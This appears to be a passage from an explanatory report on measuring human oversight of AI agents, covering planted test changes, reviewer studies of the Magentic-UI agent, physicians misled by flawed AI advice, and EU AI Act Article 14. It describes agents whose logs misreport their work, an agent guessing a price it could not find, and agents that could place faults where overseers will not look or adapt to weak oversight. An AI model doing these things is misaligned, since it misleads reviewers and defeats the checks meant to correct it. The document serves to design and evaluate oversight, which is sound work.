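A planted change must never be able to go live, even if everyone approves it. For a command, the company can change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did. For code, it could build the change in a copy of the software that isn't connected to the live system, and set the release software to block it. The company has to keep the list of tests where the release software can read it but the reviewers and the agent can't.

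Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could put its faults there. A file of the tests Ana missed would help the agent make that prediction. If the company trains the agent on reviewers' decisions, it should also leave out the planted tests, because otherwise every missed test will count as a success.

Once Ana has answered, the software should tell her if the item was a test. If it was a real change with a fault added, she needs to review the original, just as a screener has to look at the bag again. The software should also tell her when an item she rejected was not a test. Otherwise she may stop a real attack, assume that somebody planted it, and tell nobody. Buser and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which screeners who meet threats only through TIP may think a bag is safe once the system shows that no false threat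 is present. They recommend frequent covert tests partly for that reason.

Reviewers can learn to recognize planted changes, as screeners do. Planted changes are easy to recognize if they contain a harmful command unrelated to the agent's task, always arrive on the hour, or lack the agent's usual log. It is safer to take a real change and add one fault of a type that agents have produced. Before using the planted changes, the company could ask a few engineers to sort them from real ones. If the engineers do better than chance, the reviewers can too.

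Reviewers can also recognise tests they have seen before. The airport had two collections of about 1,000 images each, and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. A company with only fifty planted changes would show Ana all of them within two months. Even at the airport, scores rose over the four years until many screeners were close to the maximum, and it took twice as many tests to tell them apart. Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether the screeners had become more skilful or just more familiar with the images. A company can find out by adding new tests regularly and scoring them separately. If Ana catches 95% of the old ones and 70% of the new ones, the 70% is the better measure of her skill.

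Reviewers should know that tests exist, as the airport's screeners did. Reviewers would soon discover secret tests, and might then be less willing to admit that they had skipped a check.

### A clearer display and the same misses

If tests show that reviewers miss a lot, an obvious next step is to try a better display. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all from a large technology firm.

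In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

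The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants gave the right verdict on 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a "specification". A specification lists what a correct answer must satisfy and what the agent has assumed. Each display came with its own tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable. But an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price, and a summary of the steps won't show the mistake.

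For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full display and linked each requirement to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
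| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the old display and the new one. Overall accuracy rose by two correct verdicts because people stopped rejecting two correct answers. The new display therefore left the catch rate unchanged, and it made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

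With only 12 participants, these results are uncertain. The confidence intervals for accuracy range from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the time saving could be due to chance. Participants could also use the web freely, so some did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. The display probably contributed to the false confidence by putting a green check mark beside every requirement that the agent's log reported as met, even if the log was wrong. This could make the agent's own account more convincing to reviewers who trusted the check marks.

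The time saving may still be useful. It was about 12 seconds per item across all verdicts, or roughly three hours over 1,000 items. A reviewer who runs out of time could use those hours to check items that would otherwise go unread, which would raise compliance even if detection stayed the same.

### Doctors with a misleading adviser

Training is another possible way to help reviewers check AI output. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians in the trial had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI's suggestions. Half the physicians had only accurate suggestions, while the other half had three with planted errors. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by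 citing test results the physicians had never seen.

Physicians given accurate advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Since everyone took the course, we can't tell from the trial how much it helped, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Explanations may not help much either. In a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians, also described by Bihorac, systematically biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on restored little of the lost accuracy.

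Some researchers propose that people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. Having a second nurse start from the original order follows the same logic. Before opening a change, Ana might write down which files it should touch. If the change also touches the payment system, which wasn't on her list, she has a specific reason to check that part.

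The drawback is that people can skip the extra step too. Ben could type "looks fine" every time, and even a sincere first judgement won't help Ana if she drops it as soon as she sees a confident answer from the AI. The company would at least have a record that she changed her mind. Before relying on the step, the company should test it with planted errors to see whether people catch more of them with the step than without it.

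### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's proposals

Recording a view first is one of some two dozen measures that Mitchell and colleagues collect in their inventory of support for overseers. They sort the measures into six groups, which have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Group | Examples | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record a view first; answer "what evidence would change your mind?" | Some experiments on AI advice report less over-reliance, but users may dislike it |
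| Choice of decisions | Ask for approval only where judgement matters; review related actions together | Turan's simulation; studies of fatigue and rare targets |
| Monitoring | Planted errors; trends in review time and disagreement | Airport data for planted errors; little for the trends |
| Training | Regular work without AI; practice in judging its output | Trained physicians still did worse with flawed advice |
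| Scheduling | Compulsory breaks; rotation between tasks | Breaks reduce the decline in attention in laboratory tasks |
| Roles | Keep reviewers separate from people who gain from approval; drop output targets | No direct test on AI reviewers |

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't test the inventory. They label two of its measures as new ideas. One tracks whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could mean the agent has adapted to weak oversight.

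Their best argument for choosing among the measures is that some don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time. A tired reviewer can ignore a prompt to think harder but not a compulsory break. Rotation, separate roles and planted tests have the same advantage. But a planted test only detects a problem, so somebody must decide in advance what will happen after a miss. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. A break after a single miss is a small interruption and doesn't require proof that Ana is a bad reviewer, whereas retraining should wait for more tests.

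They also argue that tools are necessary but not enough, because even better tools can't fix long sessions or reviewers who lack the skills for the job. The third Magentic-UI study supports this view, though it had only 12 participants. A carefully designed tool made reviewing faster but didn't change how much reviewers missed.

### What Article 14 requires

European law requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, but doesn't specify how to measure it. Most coding agents fall outside this category. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them in use can understand their capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret their output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop them.

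These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments the EU agreed that year postponed them to December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

Awareness of the dangers is a weak safeguard. The Lahore physicians were still susceptible to bad advice after the course, and the survey by Wu and colleagues gave no evidence that knowing about the dangers makes developers review more carefully. A provider could add a warning about over-reliance to the instructions and arguably meet that part of the article, even if nobody's catch rate changed.

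Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Still, Article 14 does use the word "effectively", and a company that had planted tests among its reviewers' ordinary work would have much better evidence of effective oversight than one with only a training certificate and a log of approvals.

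The EU already takes this approach in aviation. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that at many airports, EU rules require a screener whose TIP score falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine.
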